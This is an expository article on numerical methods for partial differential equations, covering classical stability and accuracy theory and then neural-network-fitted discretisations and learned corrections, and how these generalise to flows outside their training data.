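# Learned solvers for partial differential equations and their errors outside the training data

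## What does a classical discretisation guarantee?

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which a quantity changes in several variables, usually position and time. PDEs describe the spread of heat through a wall and the flow of air round a wing. For most of them, nobody can write the solution as a formula, so scientists and engineers compute approximate solutions by replacing the continuous problem with a finite set of equations for values on a grid. Numerical analysts call this replacement a discretisation. Over about a century, they have worked out rules for it whose error they can bound before any computation starts, along with a theory of when the rules work. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have instead fitted the rules to sampled solutions, often with a neural network.

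### Two equations and a grid

The simplest PDE with any movement in it is linear advection,

uₜ + a uₓ = 0.

Here u(x, t) might be the concentration of dye at position x in a channel at time t. The subscripts stand for partial derivatives, and a is the constant speed of the water. The solution is u(x, t) = u₀(x − at), so the starting profile u₀ moves downstream without changing shape. Anyone can check a computed answer against this exact solution, so advection is the usual first test of a solver, though it is a harder test than it looks.

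The viscous Burgers equation,

uₜ + u uₓ = ν uₓₓ,

makes the speed equal to u itself and adds a viscosity ν, which smooths u much as conduction smooths temperature. High parts of a profile now travel faster than the low parts ahead of them and catch up. The front steepens until viscosity flattens it as fast as the motion sharpens it. What remains is a shock, a thin layer across which u drops steeply. For a drop of size J the settled profile follows the curve tanh(x/δ), with thickness δ = 4ν/J, so half the viscosity gives a shock half as thick. With no viscosity at all the shock is a jump.

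Solving either equation numerically requires grid points a distance h apart, a time step Δt and a stencil. A stencil is a set of neighbouring grid values, with coefficients, used to estimate a derivative at a point. Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy (1928), in *On the Partial Difference Equations of Mathematical Physics*, studied this replacement of derivatives by difference quotients before digital computers existed, as a way to prove that solutions exist.

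### Truncation error and order

Suppose u is smooth and we want its slope u′ at x from the two neighbouring values. Taylor's theorem expands each of them about x:

u(x + h) = u + h u′ + h²u″/2 + h³u‴/6 + …

u(x − h) = u − h u′ + h²u″/2 − h³u‴/6 + …

Subtracting the second line from the first removes u and u″, and dividing by 2h gives the central difference:

[u(x + h) − u(x − h)] / 2h = u′ + h²u‴/6 + …

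Taylor's theorem with remainder shows that the error equals h²/6 times the value of u‴ at some point between x − h and x + h, so its size is at most h²M/6, where M is the maximum of |u‴| on that interval.

The truncation error of a discrete formula is what is left over when the exact solution is substituted into it. The formula is consistent if this error goes to zero as the grid spacing h shrinks, and it has order of accuracy p if the error shrinks like hᵖ. The central difference has order 2. The one-sided difference [u(x) − u(x − h)]/h has error −hu″/2 and order 1. For a complete time-stepping scheme, Trefethen's *Accuracy, Stability, and Convergence* (1994) defines order p by the error of one step that starts from the exact solution. That error must be of size Δtᵖ⁺¹, because a run to a fixed time takes about 1/Δt steps and their errors add up.

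We can also describe this error in terms of waves. The function u = exp(ikx) is a wave with wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. Differentiation multiplies this wave by ik, while the central difference multiplies it by i sin(kh)/h. The central difference therefore returns the true derivative times sin θ/θ, where the scaled wavenumber θ = kh is a dimensionless measure of how coarsely the grid samples the wave. The table gives the resulting errors alongside those of the standard fourth-order formula, [−u(x + 2h) + 8u(x + h) − 8u(x − h) + u(x − 2h)]/(12h).

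| θ = kh | Grid points per wavelength | Relative error, order 2 | Relative error, order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25.1 | 1.0% | 0.013% |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 4.1% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| π/2 | 4 | 36% | 15% |
| π | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The relative error depends on the wavenumber and the grid spacing h only through their product θ, so a long wave on a coarse grid can have the same relative error as a short wave on a fine one. Halving h halves θ for every wave, and for small θ this divides the second-order error by about four and the fourth-order error by about sixteen. Both formulas are most accurate as θ goes to zero, because Taylor expansion sets their coefficients by matching derivatives there. At θ = π the wave alternates up and down from one grid point to the next, so the values on either side of any point are equal and both formulas give a slope of zero.

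### Stability and convergence

A small error at each step does not ensure a small error at the end. Trefethen notes that L. F. Richardson, who originated finite-difference methods for PDEs, did not discover this even though he published a book on weather prediction by such methods in 1922. Trefethen demonstrates the problem with the leapfrog scheme, which uses central differences in space and time, by moving a smooth bump about 25 grid points wide at speed 1. With a time step of Δt = 0.9h, where h is the grid spacing, the bump travels correctly. With Δt = 1.1h, the errors in each step are hardly larger, but a sawtooth with four points per wavelength grows out of them and destroys the bump. The sawtooth's calculated growth factor is 1.56 per step, or about 7,000 over twenty steps.

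A scheme is stable if there is a fixed limit to how much it can amplify any starting data over a given time, however fine the grid. For linear schemes with constant coefficients, John von Neumann's test determines stability from the factor g(θ) by which one step multiplies a wave with scaled wavenumber θ. The scheme is stable if |g(θ)| is at most 1 plus a constant times Δt for every θ from −π to π. The most obvious scheme for advection, which uses a forward difference in time and a central difference in space, fails this test. With r = aΔt/h, its factor is g = 1 − ir sin θ, whose size exceeds 1 for nearly every wave. At r = 0.5, the wave with θ = π/2 grows by a factor of 1.118 per step, or about seventy thousand in a hundred steps. The upwind scheme replaces the central difference with a one-sided difference on the side the flow comes from. It is stable whenever r lies between 0 and 1, even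 though it has a lower order of accuracy in space.

The limit r ≤ 1 also has a geometrical explanation, due to Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy. An explicit three-point scheme moves information by at most one grid cell per step. If the true solution moves further than that, the scheme computes its new value without data that the answer depends on, and refining the grid at fixed r does not help. The CFL condition, named after their initials, rules this out. It is necessary but not sufficient, since the forward-central scheme satisfies it for r ≤ 1 and still blows up. For the heat equation uₜ = uₓₓ, the explicit scheme needs Δt ≤ h²/2, which is far stricter than the CFL argument requires.

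The central theorem of the subject, proved by Lax and Richtmyer (1956) in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, is that for a well-posed linear problem (one whose solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the starting data) a consistent scheme converges to the true solution if and only if it is stable. The direction used in practice, that stability implies convergence, has a short proof. Let E carry the exact solution forward by one step and let C be one step of the scheme. The error after n steps from the starting data u₀, Cⁿu₀ − Eⁿu₀, is a sum of n terms of the form Cʲ(C − E)Eⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲu₀. Each term is the error the scheme makes in one step from the exact solution, carried forward by the scheme's remaining steps. Consistency makes each one-step error smaller than εΔt, where ε shrinks as the grid is refined, and stability limits its growth to some constant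 factor K, so the total error after time T is at most KεT.

Convergence here means convergence for every initial state. Lax and Richtmyer noted that an unstable scheme can give good answers for special initial data, but the data would have to be chosen with "diabolical care", and rounding errors would usually spoil the result. Similarly, Trefethen notes that a scheme can violate the CFL condition and still converge if the initial data are so smooth that their values in one region determine them everywhere. Good results on a few favourable initial states are therefore weak evidence that a scheme converges.

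The theorem does not cover nonlinear equations such as Burgers' equation. In practice, people freeze the coefficients at local values and apply von Neumann's test to the resulting linear equation, a practice that Lax and Richtmyer described in 1956 as "so far apparently without misfortune". Some theory still holds for conservation laws, which describe quantities that move around but are never created or destroyed. The Lax–Wendroff theorem (restated in Wu, Zhang and Shu, 2025, *High Order Numerical Methods Preserving Invariant Domain for Hyperbolic and Related Systems*) applies to locally conservative schemes, in which whatever leaves one cell enters the next. It guarantees that if such a scheme converges with its oscillations under control, the limit is a solution in the integral sense, which permits jumps, but it does not guarantee that the scheme converges.

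### The equation a scheme really solves

Truncation error has a size, and it also has a character, which one can find by asking what PDE the grid values do satisfy. Thaler, Paehler and Adams (2019), in *Sparse Identification of Truncation Errors*, work through the upwind scheme. Assume a smooth function v that passes through all the computed values, put it into the scheme and expand each term:

vₜ + a vₓ + (Δt/2) vₜₜ − (ah/2) vₓₓ + … = 0.

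To leading order vₜₜ equals a²vₓₓ, and the substitution gives the modified equation

vₜ + a vₓ = (ah/2)(1 − r) vₓₓ + …

The right-hand side is a diffusion term that the original equation does not contain, so the effect is called numerical diffusion. The upwind scheme is a first-order approximation to advection but a second-order approximation to this advection-diffusion equation, as LeVeque points out in *Finite Volume Methods for Hyperbolic Problems*. With a = 1, h = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the diffusion coefficient is 0.0025. A wave of length 1 then loses about 9% of its height in one unit of time, while a wave of length 0.1, which still spans ten grid points, falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its height. In a Burgers calculation with ν = 0.001 and speeds near 1, upwinding on that grid would spread the shock roughly as if the viscosity were 0.0035.

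Second-order schemes produce a different kind of error. The Lax–Wendroff scheme adds a correction that cancels the diffusion. LeVeque gives its leading error term, which is in vₓₓₓ with coefficient −(ah²/6)(1 − r²). This term makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds, so ripples appear behind any steep front in the computed profile.

The modified equation can also show that a scheme is inconsistent. The Lax–Friedrichs scheme stabilises the forward-central one by replacing the old value at each point with the average of its two neighbours. MIT's *Modified Equation* (2009) lecture notes derive its numerical diffusion as (h²/2Δt)(1 − r²). If Δt is proportional to h, this term vanishes as the grid is refined. If Δt is proportional to h², it tends to a positive constant, and the scheme converges smoothly to the solution of an advection–diffusion equation instead of the original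 advection equation.

Warming and Hyett (1974), in *The modified equation approach to the stability and accuracy analysis*, gave the modified equation method its standard form and held that, apart from rounding error, the modified equation is the PDE the scheme actually solves. Strictly, this is true only if the equation keeps its whole infinite series of terms. *A critical analysis of the modified equation technique of Warming and Hyett* (1990) objects that an equation of infinite order without fixed boundary conditions is not well defined, and accepts the technique only as a way of expanding the logarithm of von Neumann's factor g in powers of θ. The first term or two are still an excellent guide for well-resolved waves, but a poor one for waves near θ = π, where the discarded terms are as large as the ones kept.

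### Smooth solutions, and shocks

The bound h²M/6 holds for any u whose third derivative is bounded by M in absolute value, wherever u came from. If the problem is linear and the scheme is stable, it also gives a bound on the error of the whole computation.

The convergence rate of a classical discretisation can be checked without knowing the exact answer. For example, the slope of sin x at x = 0 is 1, and the central difference gives 0.8415 with h = 1, 0.9589 with h = 0.5 and 0.9896 with h = 0.25. Successive results differ by 0.1174 and 0.0308, a ratio of 3.8, which is close to the 4 expected of a second-order formula when h is halved. For such a formula, a third of the last difference estimates the remaining error, which gives 0.0103 here, compared with a true error of 0.0104. A ratio far from 4 would suggest that the grid is still too coarse for the theory to apply or that the code has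 a bug.

The error bound is weak when M is large. In the middle of a Burgers shock, the third derivative has size J/δ³, where J is the drop across the shock and δ is its thickness. The central difference there gives the true slope times tanh(s)/s, where s = h/δ and h is the grid spacing. With ν = 0.01 and J = 2, the thickness is 0.02, and the error in the slope is 0.3% for h = 0.002, 24% for h = 0.02 and 80% for h = 0.1. The bound still holds on the coarsest grid, but it is much larger than the slope itself and therefore useless. A finer grid reduces the error, but if the viscosity is ten times smaller, the computation needs ten times as many points in each direction and about ten times as many time steps, which in three dimensions multiplies the work by about ten thousand.

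No choice of stencil coefficients can resolve waves that are too short for the grid. Because of aliasing, a wave with θ = 2π − 0.5 has the same values at the grid points as one with θ = −0.5, so no stencil can tell them apart from those values alone.

Linear schemes of second or higher order can produce ripples near a jump. Sergei Godunov proved in 1959 that a linear scheme which keeps every monotone profile monotone has order of accuracy at most 1. For advection, let the new value at each point be a weighted sum of old values, with weight cₘ on the neighbour m places away. Applied to a step of height 1, the scheme produces differences between adjacent points equal to the weights, so none of the weights can be negative. If the profile moves r cells per time step, consistency requires the weights to add up to 1 and the weighted average of m to be −r. The weights can therefore be treated as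 probabilities. Second-order accuracy would also require the weighted average of m² to be r², which means that the weights have zero variance and all sit on one neighbour. That is possible only if r is a whole number and the scheme merely shifts the data along the grid.

Many statements of the theorem, including the one in *A Simple and Effective High-Order Shock-Capturing Limiter for Discontinuous Galerkin Methods* (2015), describe the schemes it covers as those that create no new extrema. Wu and colleagues call this a common misconception, because Lax–Friedrichs satisfies the monotonicity condition and can still produce a new extremum from data that both rise and fall. They add a second limit that also applies to nonlinear schemes. On a fixed uniform grid, no scheme's root-mean-square error converges faster than order one half at a jump, so reducing the error tenfold takes at least a hundred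 times as many points.

Godunov's own scheme is first-order accurate. According to Toro (2026), in *Philip L. Roe, the British Scientist. The Cranfield Years and Beyond*, it stores one average value per grid cell, treats each boundary between cells as a jump between two constant states, and uses the exact solution of that small problem to find how much flows across. Later designers kept this framework but avoided the theorem's limit by using nonlinear schemes. They replaced the constant in each cell with a sloping line and used a slope limiter to restrict the slope. One common limiter compares the differences to the left and right neighbours and takes the smaller, or zero if their signs disagree. This gives second order in smooth flow and first order at a shock. *On shock capturing in smoothed particle hydrodynamics* (2024) identifies this drop in order as a consequence of suppressing ripples.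 The limiter also flattens the tops of smooth hills because it treats them like the edges of ripples, and Wu and colleagues note that limiters of this kind lose their high order near every extremum.

The usual fifth-order weighted essentially non-oscillatory (WENO) scheme estimates the value at a cell's edge from three overlapping stencils of three cells each, weighting each stencil by how smooth its data are. Where the solution is smooth, the weights combine the three into a single fifth-order formula. Where one stencil contains a jump, its weight drops almost to zero and the estimate relies on the others. Wu and colleagues find that WENO schemes generally resolve shocks better than low-order schemes despite the half-order limit, because they add less artificial viscosity. In extreme flows they can still produce a negative density or pressure, which makes the computed speed of sound imaginary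 and usually causes the run to fail, so practitioners add further limiters to prevent this.

Limiters and WENO weights are hand-written functions that compute stencil coefficients from a few neighbouring grid values. They assume only that the solution is smooth on at least one side of a jump. Solutions of a particular equation are far more regular than that. For example, between two grid points on either side of a settled Burgers shock, the solution follows a tanh curve whose thickness is determined by the viscosity ν and the size of the drop. Taylor coefficients don't use this information because they are derived to work for every smooth function. On grids too coarse for Taylor coefficients, researchers have tried fitting the coefficients to sampled solutions instead.

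## How is a discretisation fitted to sampled solutions?

Researchers first run a slow simulation on a fine grid and save its output as examples. They then adjust the parameters of a faster solver until its results on a coarse grid match those examples as closely as possible. The parameters are usually the weights of a neural network, a function that alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear operation. An optimiser calculates how the total mismatch (the loss) would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this tens of thousands of times.

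### Where the network sits

An ordinary solver computes U_next = S(U), where U is the set of values on the coarse grid at one moment and S is one step of a classical scheme. A network N can enter this step at three places.

The network can supply the stencil coefficients while the scheme keeps its form. The coefficients, which Taylor expansion would otherwise fix, then depend on the nearby grid values, giving U_next = S(U; α), with α = N(U). This is a fitted discretisation, often called learned interpolation in papers on fluid flow. In learned correction, the classical scheme takes its usual step and the network adds an adjustment to the result, giving U_next = S(U) + N(S(U)). The network can also replace the scheme, U_next = N(U), which makes it an emulator. Wei, List and colleagues (2025) divide the field along the same lines in *INC*.

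The choice between a fitted discretisation, a learned correction and an emulator determines how much of classical numerical theory still applies. A fitted discretisation in flux form only moves dye between cells, so the total stays right even if the network's output is nonsense and the distribution is wrong. A learned correction can add or remove dye unless its designer prevents it, and an emulator has no underlying numerical scheme. However, a correction can make up for a missing physical process or an inaccurate time step, which stencil coefficients can do only indirectly. An emulator can also take far longer time steps than would keep an explicit scheme stable.

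### From fine solutions to stencil coefficients

*Learning data driven discretizations for partial differential equations* (Bar-Sinai, Hoyer and colleagues, 2018) is the founding example of the fitted stencil. It used three equations in one space dimension: Burgers' equation with a random force; the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation, which describes solitary waves in a canal and has essentially no dissipation; and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation, a model of flame fronts whose solutions are chaotic.

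They first computed solutions accurate enough to treat as exact. For Burgers' equation, they used a fifth-order WENO scheme on 512 points, with viscosity ν = 0.01 and a periodic domain of length 2π. Each run started from u = 0 and was driven by a force, a sum of 20 sine waves with random amplitudes and phases, each with 3 to 6 wavelengths in the domain. The KdV and KS runs had no force and used 256 points, and each started from a different random sum of ten long waves. The group took 8,000 snapshots from 800 runs of each equation.

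The next step was coarse-graining, which here means replacing each block of fine cells with its average. The resample factor is the number of fine cells in a block. A factor of 8 turns the 512 Burgers cells into 64 cells of width 0.098, nearly five times the thickness of a shock across which u drops by 2. A factor of 32 leaves only 16 cells, fewer than three per wavelength for the shortest forcing waves. The group also tried keeping single fine-grid values instead of averages, and got worse results.

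Averages have a practical advantage, because the conservation law gives an exact equation for them. If Uᵢ is the average of u over a cell of width h, then

dUᵢ/dt = −(Jᵢ₊½ − Jᵢ₋½)/h + Fᵢ,

where J = u²/2 − νuₓ is the flux at a cell edge and Fᵢ is the average force in the cell. This holds for cells of any width. The only things missing are the values of u and uₓ at the edges, and the network's job is to help estimate them.

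The network has three convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every grid position and so treat a shock the same way wherever it is. Each layer has 32 filters that span five cells, so an output depends on at most 13 neighbouring cells. The outputs are the coefficients of a six-point stencil, with one set of six for u and another for uₓ, and each estimate is the weighted sum of the six averages. The coefficients vary in space and time because the averages do. WENO schemes also adapt their stencils to the data, but by a hand-written rule. An extra linear step after the network forces every set of coefficients to be at least first-order accurate.

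The loss is the mean squared difference between the scheme's dUᵢ/dt and the value from the fine solution. Training therefore needs no target coefficients, and the optimiser can let an error in uₓ offset an error in u if that makes the flux more accurate. Fitting took 40,000 optimiser steps and less than an hour on one graphics processor. The group fitted a separate network for each equation and each resample factor. They then used the formula for dUᵢ/dt like any other finite-volume scheme, with a standard Runge–Kutta time integrator.

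They also fitted a much simpler alternative, which uses one set of coefficients everywhere for each equation and resample factor and needs no network at run time.

### Why a coarse grid can be enough

Suppose a Burgers shock is much thinner than a cell, with u = 1 on its left and u = 0 on its right, and three neighbouring cells have averages 1, 0.3 and 0. If we know that the solution is a thin shock, we can infer from the averages that it is 30% of the way across the middle cell. The flux is then 0.5 at that cell's left edge, where u = 1, and 0 at its right edge, where u = 0. The middle average therefore grows at a rate of 0.5/h, where h is the cell width, which is the exact rate for a shock moving at speed 0.5.

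A formula that assumes smoothness is inaccurate on the same numbers. Averaging neighbouring cells gives u = 0.65 at the middle cell's left edge and 0.15 at its right edge, so the fluxes are 0.21 and 0.01 (ignoring the small viscous part). The middle cell's average then rises at 0.2/h, less than half the correct rate. The cell to its left receives a flux of 0.5 and passes on only 0.21, so its average rises above 1, which is how the ripples beside a shock begin.

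Knowing the equation therefore makes up for some of the missing resolution. Solutions of Burgers' equation are mostly smooth stretches with shocks between them, and the height of a settled shock determines its width and profile. Bar-Sinai and colleagues argue more generally that the functions an equation produces, its solution manifold, are a tiny part of the set of all functions. For some dissipative equations, including the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, mathematicians have proved that the solutions settle onto a set of finite dimension. This supports their argument, but it doesn't follow that a few neighbouring averages are enough to locate a solution within that set.

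Coarse cell averages do not, in general, contain enough information to predict their own future values exactly. Polemitis, Christakis and Drikakis (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Memory, Conditioning, and Dissipative Decay in Coarse Upwind Finite-Volume Prediction*, give a simple example in which a coarse cell consists of two fine cells holding either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The average is 0.5 in both cases, but if the flow goes to the right, an upwind step carries material out of the cell only in the case (0, 1). By their formula, with 64 coarse cells of 8 fine cells each, exact prediction over seven or more steps takes 441 numbers in addition to the 64 averages, which is almost as many as the 512 values in the fine state. Much of that extra detail matters only briefly, since the upwind scheme's numerical diffusion gradually erases it.

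When several fine solutions share the same coarse values and the loss is the squared error in the flux, the best possible network returns the average flux over all the training samples with those values. The averages 1, 0.3 and 0 from the earlier example could come from a thin shock, with a flux of 0.5 at the left edge, or from a gentle slope, with a flux near 0.21. If the training set contains both in equal numbers, the ideal fit returns about 0.36, which is wrong for both. Letting the network take in more cells makes such coincidences rarer. Where they remain, the accuracy of the fit depends on how closely the training samples resemble the solution being computed.

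Nasser and Adcroft (2026), in *Design principles for stable and generalizable data-driven discretizations*, measured this ambiguity for linear advection. They slid a step, a straight ramp and a sine wave across a three-cell stencil and plotted the exact flux against the curvature of the cell averages. At Courant numbers (the fraction of a cell that the flow crosses per time step) of 0.01 and 0.5, the profiles gave different curves, so no function of three cell averages can give the exact flux for all of them. Near a Courant number of 1, the curves merged into the upwind scheme. The sine wave's curve nearly matched a classical third-order scheme. They conclude that a fitted scheme is unlikely to beat a derived one as long as its loss uses numerical analysts' usual measures of accuracy.

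This pessimism is more justified for linear advection than for Burgers' equation. Advection carries any profile along unchanged, so every function is a possible solution, and any regularity the optimiser can exploit has to come from the choice of starting profiles. Burgers' equation turns nearly every starting profile into shocks of a known shape, which the optimiser can exploit.

### Results on the three equations

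Bar-Sinai and colleagues tested the Burgers networks on new random forces from the same distribution. Averaged over space and over times up to 15, the error matched that of a standard finite-volume scheme on a grid about eight times finer, but that scheme was low-order. Compared with WENO, a stronger baseline, the networks were more accurate only on coarse grids. The fixed fitted coefficients, combined with Godunov's flux rule, also did surprisingly well. They were about as accurate as WENO and more stable at coarse resolution.

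For all three equations the group also recorded how long a run stayed roughly correct, with at least 80% of grid points keeping their error below a generous threshold. In 100 runs per equation, the networks' median time matched or beat that of every other method at every resample factor, with the largest advantage on coarse grids. The group estimates that the networks can use a grid four to eight times coarser than standard finite differences allow, though they too failed at large enough resample factors.

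A user would want to train on a small domain, where fine simulations take less computation, and then compute on a large one. The group tested this on a domain ten times longer, and the errors almost exactly matched those on the training domain. They used 30 to 60 forcing waves across the longer domain, which kept the wavenumber k between 3 and 6, as in training. The network's local inputs were therefore nearly the same, so the test gives little evidence about longer or shorter waves. The long domain did contain one new feature, stretches longer than 2π on which u is positive throughout. These cannot occur in the training runs, where the average of u over the whole domain stays at zero.

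The group trained each network ten times because the results varied a good deal with the random starting weights and the order of the data, and a low training loss did not ensure a stable simulation. The published curves mostly show the best run, and a supplement shows the worst ones. The supplement also compares six designs with different amounts of built-in physics, from a network that predicts dUᵢ/dt directly to one that supplies constrained coefficients to the known flux formula. Only the designs with constrained coefficients gave consistent results for every equation and grid, and for Burgers and KS they did so on all ten runs. The constraints helped most on fine grids. One likely reason is that a fine grid requires short time steps, so a simulation of the same length applies the network many more times.

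The coefficients can be partly interpreted. Like a classical upwind scheme, the network put more weight on the side the flow comes from, although nobody had built that in. Near a shock, it placed large weights on both sides of the jump, which WENO is designed to avoid.

### From one dimension to turbulence

In *Learned discretizations for passive scalar advection in a 2-D turbulent flow*, Zhuang, Kochkov and colleagues (2020) extended the fitted stencil to two dimensions, using it to simulate dye stirred by a turbulent velocity field. Their scheme was as accurate as classical flux-limited schemes while using a grid four times coarser in each direction. Kochkov, Smith and colleagues (2021) then applied the idea to the flow itself in *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics*.

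They solved the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid, in which the velocity transports itself, as in Burgers' equation, and is also affected by viscosity, pressure and a force. A steady sinusoidal force kept the flow turbulent. The Reynolds number, which measures the strength of transport relative to viscosity, was 1,000. The fine simulations had 2,048 cells in each direction and the fitted solver had 64, a resample factor of 32.

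In their learned interpolation, the network outputs the weights used to estimate velocity on the faces of each cell from a 4 × 4 patch of neighbours. The sixteen weights must add up to one, so the network outputs fifteen numbers for each estimate, and the eight estimates per cell require 120 outputs. Ordinary numerical code does everything else, including viscosity, the flux balance and the pressure step that keeps the fluid incompressible. In their learned correction, the network outputs only two numbers per cell, which adjust the two velocity components after the ordinary coarse step.

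Kochkov and colleagues also changed the loss. They ran the coarse solver for 32 steps from a fine-grid state and summed the squared velocity errors over all the steps, whereas the earlier loss compared time derivatives at one moment. Minimising the new loss requires calculating how a weight used at an early step affects the error at a later one. This takes a differentiable solver, a program that can trace derivatives backwards through each of its own operations, so they wrote a new flow solver. With such an unrolled loss, the network receives its own slightly wrong outputs as input during training, as it will in use.

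On new starting states of the training flow, learned interpolation stayed close to the reference for as long as an ordinary simulation with about ten times as many cells in each direction. Learned correction matched one with about eight times as many. Both kinds of model varied little across nine training runs each.

Their tests on unseen flows are more informative than a change of starting state:

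| Test flow | What changed | Result for learned interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger domain | Twice the size, same forcing | Same gain as on the training domain |
| Decaying turbulence | No forcing, so eddies merge and grow | As accurate as a grid about 7 times finer |
| Reynolds number 4,000 | Smaller eddies, with the grid spacing halved | As accurate as a grid about 7 times finer |

The last row tests the network at a Reynolds number of 4,000 on a grid with half the training spacing. In two-dimensional turbulence, the smallest eddies shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the Reynolds number, so they are half as large at 4,000 as at 1,000 and span the same number of cells on the finer grid. In terms of the scaled wavenumber θ = kh, the eddies were therefore similar to those in training, but their arrangement was more complicated. Kochkov and colleagues expect the method to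 work for any flow whose local structures resemble those in training. Their result is strong evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show how the same network would perform at 4,000 on the original grid. They retrained the network for finer or coarser working grids at the training Reynolds number.

Two emulators tested on the same flows occasionally performed best in a single test, but their results depended heavily on the random starting weights, and they were much less reliable on unseen flows.

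### Training a correction with the solver running

*RECAST* (2026) distinguishes two errors in a coarse simulation. A coarse grid cannot show fine detail, and it also moves the large features wrongly because it lacks the small ones that would have pushed them. A network that sharpens the finished output deals only with the missing detail, so if the simulation has drifted, the result can look convincing but show the wrong flow. This is the reason to correct the solver as it runs.

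Um, Brand and colleagues (2020), in *Solver-in-the-Loop*, compared ways of training such a correction. The simplest is supervised training on ordinary coarse runs, in which the network learns the difference between the coarse solver's output and the coarse-grained reference. But once the correction is working, the solver reaches states that uncorrected runs never reach, so the training data don't include them. A partial remedy is to compute corrections in advance by a least-squares method, so that the training states lie nearer the reference. In the solver-in-the-loop approach, the network corrects the solver during training for up to 128 steps, and the optimiser backpropagates the error through all of them.

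The table gives the mean absolute error in velocity for reference solutions on a grid four times finer.

| Flow | No correction | Fitted to ordinary coarse runs | Fitted to precomputed corrections | Solver in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake behind a cylinder, 2D | 0.146 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Buoyant plume, 2D | 1.590 | 1.080 | 1.373 | 0.620 |
| Burgers with random forcing | 0.248 | 0.159 | 0.218 | 0.158 |
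| Wake behind a cylinder, 3D | 0.167 | 0.144 | – | 0.130 |

All the test flows came from parameter ranges different from those in training. For the plume, the test runs started from different initial conditions, which led to different structures and speeds. The networks within each row of the table had the same size, so the gain in the wake comes from the training method alone. The gain vanishes for forced Burgers, plausibly because, as Um and colleagues explain, a random force keeps disturbing the flow, so the present state does not determine the future and training on long runs helps little. In the 3D wake the average error fell by 22%, but the spread between test cases was larger than that improvement.

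*Mosaic* (2026), a benchmark study, casts doubt on the view, generally held for several years, that training through the solver is worth the extra effort. It trained a small correction network for each of four differentiable solvers on a 64 × 64 grid, with a 256 × 256 reference. It compared supervised training on single intervals with training over 16 intervals, both with and without derivatives traced through the solver. Averaged over three random seeds, supervised training gave the lowest test error for three of the four solvers, and 16-interval training never did better with the solver derivatives than without them. The flow was again two-dimensional and sinusoidally forced, and earlier work on it had found the opposite ranking. Three seeds and one small network don't settle the matter, but the benefit evidently depends on the set-up, so training through a solver is worth comparing with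 the simpler methods in each new case.

### Fitted slopes at shocks

In *A data-driven learned discretization approach in finite volume schemes*, de Romèmont, Renac and colleagues (2024) returned to shocks, which do not occur in incompressible turbulence. They included shocks in the Euler equations for a gas without viscosity. They started from a second-order scheme with a slope limiter, kept the limiter, and let a network supply the coefficients for the slopes. They considered one-step training sufficient because the limiter already suppresses ripples. Their loss adds penalties for shocks that break the entropy condition (which rules out jumps that no real gas produces) and for growth in the total variation, the summed size of all the rises and falls in the profile.

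The network was trained only at a resample factor of 2, for stability, and the scheme was then run at larger factors. One Burgers test used 32 cells against a reference of 1,024. The network reduced the error around shocks. On a smooth sine wave, the scheme converged identically with and without the network, which agrees with Nasser and Adcroft's finding that classical formulas are already nearly exact there. In a wind tunnel with a step in its floor, the network improved accuracy by 19%, but oscillations appeared near the corner. The classical scheme was faster at equal error.

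Nasser and Adcroft fitted the limiter itself with a network. They rescale the values in each stencil to run from 0 to 1 before passing them to the network, and undo the scaling afterwards. Adding a constant to the solution, or multiplying the solution by a constant, then changes the flux in exactly the same way. For a three-cell stencil, only one free number remains after rescaling, so a training set can cover every possible input. Different solution profiles can still produce the same input, and Nasser and Adcroft regard the choice of training data as the dominant influence on accuracy and stability.

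They trained twenty such limiters and kept the best. After one trip round the domain, its mean error was 0.043, against 0.062 for a comparable classical limiter. Most of the gain came on smooth random waves like those in the training set. On a mixture of square, triangular and rounded shapes, the error was only about 5% lower. Because they picked the best limiter by this same error measure, a single training run would probably do worse.

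### Moving the correction into the equation

In several recent solvers, the network adds a correction term to the right-hand side of the PDE instead of adjusting the result after each step. The time integrator then handles this term together with the rest of the equation. Wei and colleagues argue for this approach by following a small error through one step. If the network makes an error ε in the state, the next state is wrong by (1 + ΔtL)ε, where L measures how strongly the equation amplifies disturbances. If it makes an error ε in the added term, the next state is wrong by only Δt·ε, which is much smaller when the time step is small.

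The argument assumes that ε is the same size in both cases, which favours the added term. To change the state by a given amount in one step, the added term has to be 1/Δt times larger than a direct correction. If the network's errors grow in proportion to its output, that factor cancels most of the advantage. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. On Burgers' equation over 4,000 steps, the added term reduced the squared error by 39% to 99% compared with direct corrections, depending on the network and grid. For flow over a backward-facing step, the reduction was 97%. On the KS equation, the score for agreement with the reference rose by up to 159% for one type of network and by about 3% for another, whose structure closely resembles the underlying solver. Wei and colleagues expect less benefit in strongly damped problems and with implicit schemes that take long steps.

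*Diff-NekRS* (2026) trains the added term at supercomputer scale, over many steps of a three-dimensional flow solver. The network computes a bounded force for each grid element from the velocities around it. The code then subtracts the average force over the whole domain, so the correction exerts no net force on the fluid. Constraints like this restore some of the conservation that an unconstrained correction loses.

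Other groups have changed the network's training target. *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics* (2026) concerns large eddy simulation (LES), which computes the large eddies and models the effect of the small ones. The method adds a force that nudges a coarse simulation towards reference data, records that force, and trains a network to predict it from the coarse state. The force compensates for both the missing eddies and the truncation error of the particular coarse scheme, so the network partly learns the errors of the scheme it is trained with. The study therefore repeats the procedure with different schemes and gives each its own correction.

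Learned corrections are now used in high-order solvers too. *Accelerating high-order energy-stable discontinous Galerkin solver using auto-differentiation and neural networks* (2025) trains a correction for a scheme that stores a polynomial in each cell, so that cubic polynomials follow a reference solution of degree seven. With 16 steps unrolled during training, the error fell about tenfold, and the improvement lasted for several times the training interval. For turbulence near walls, *Differentiable Hybrid Neural-CFD Modelling of Wall-Bounded Turbulence* (2026) trains networks inside the solver at Reynolds numbers of 600 and 1,200, then runs them without further training at values up to 6,500.

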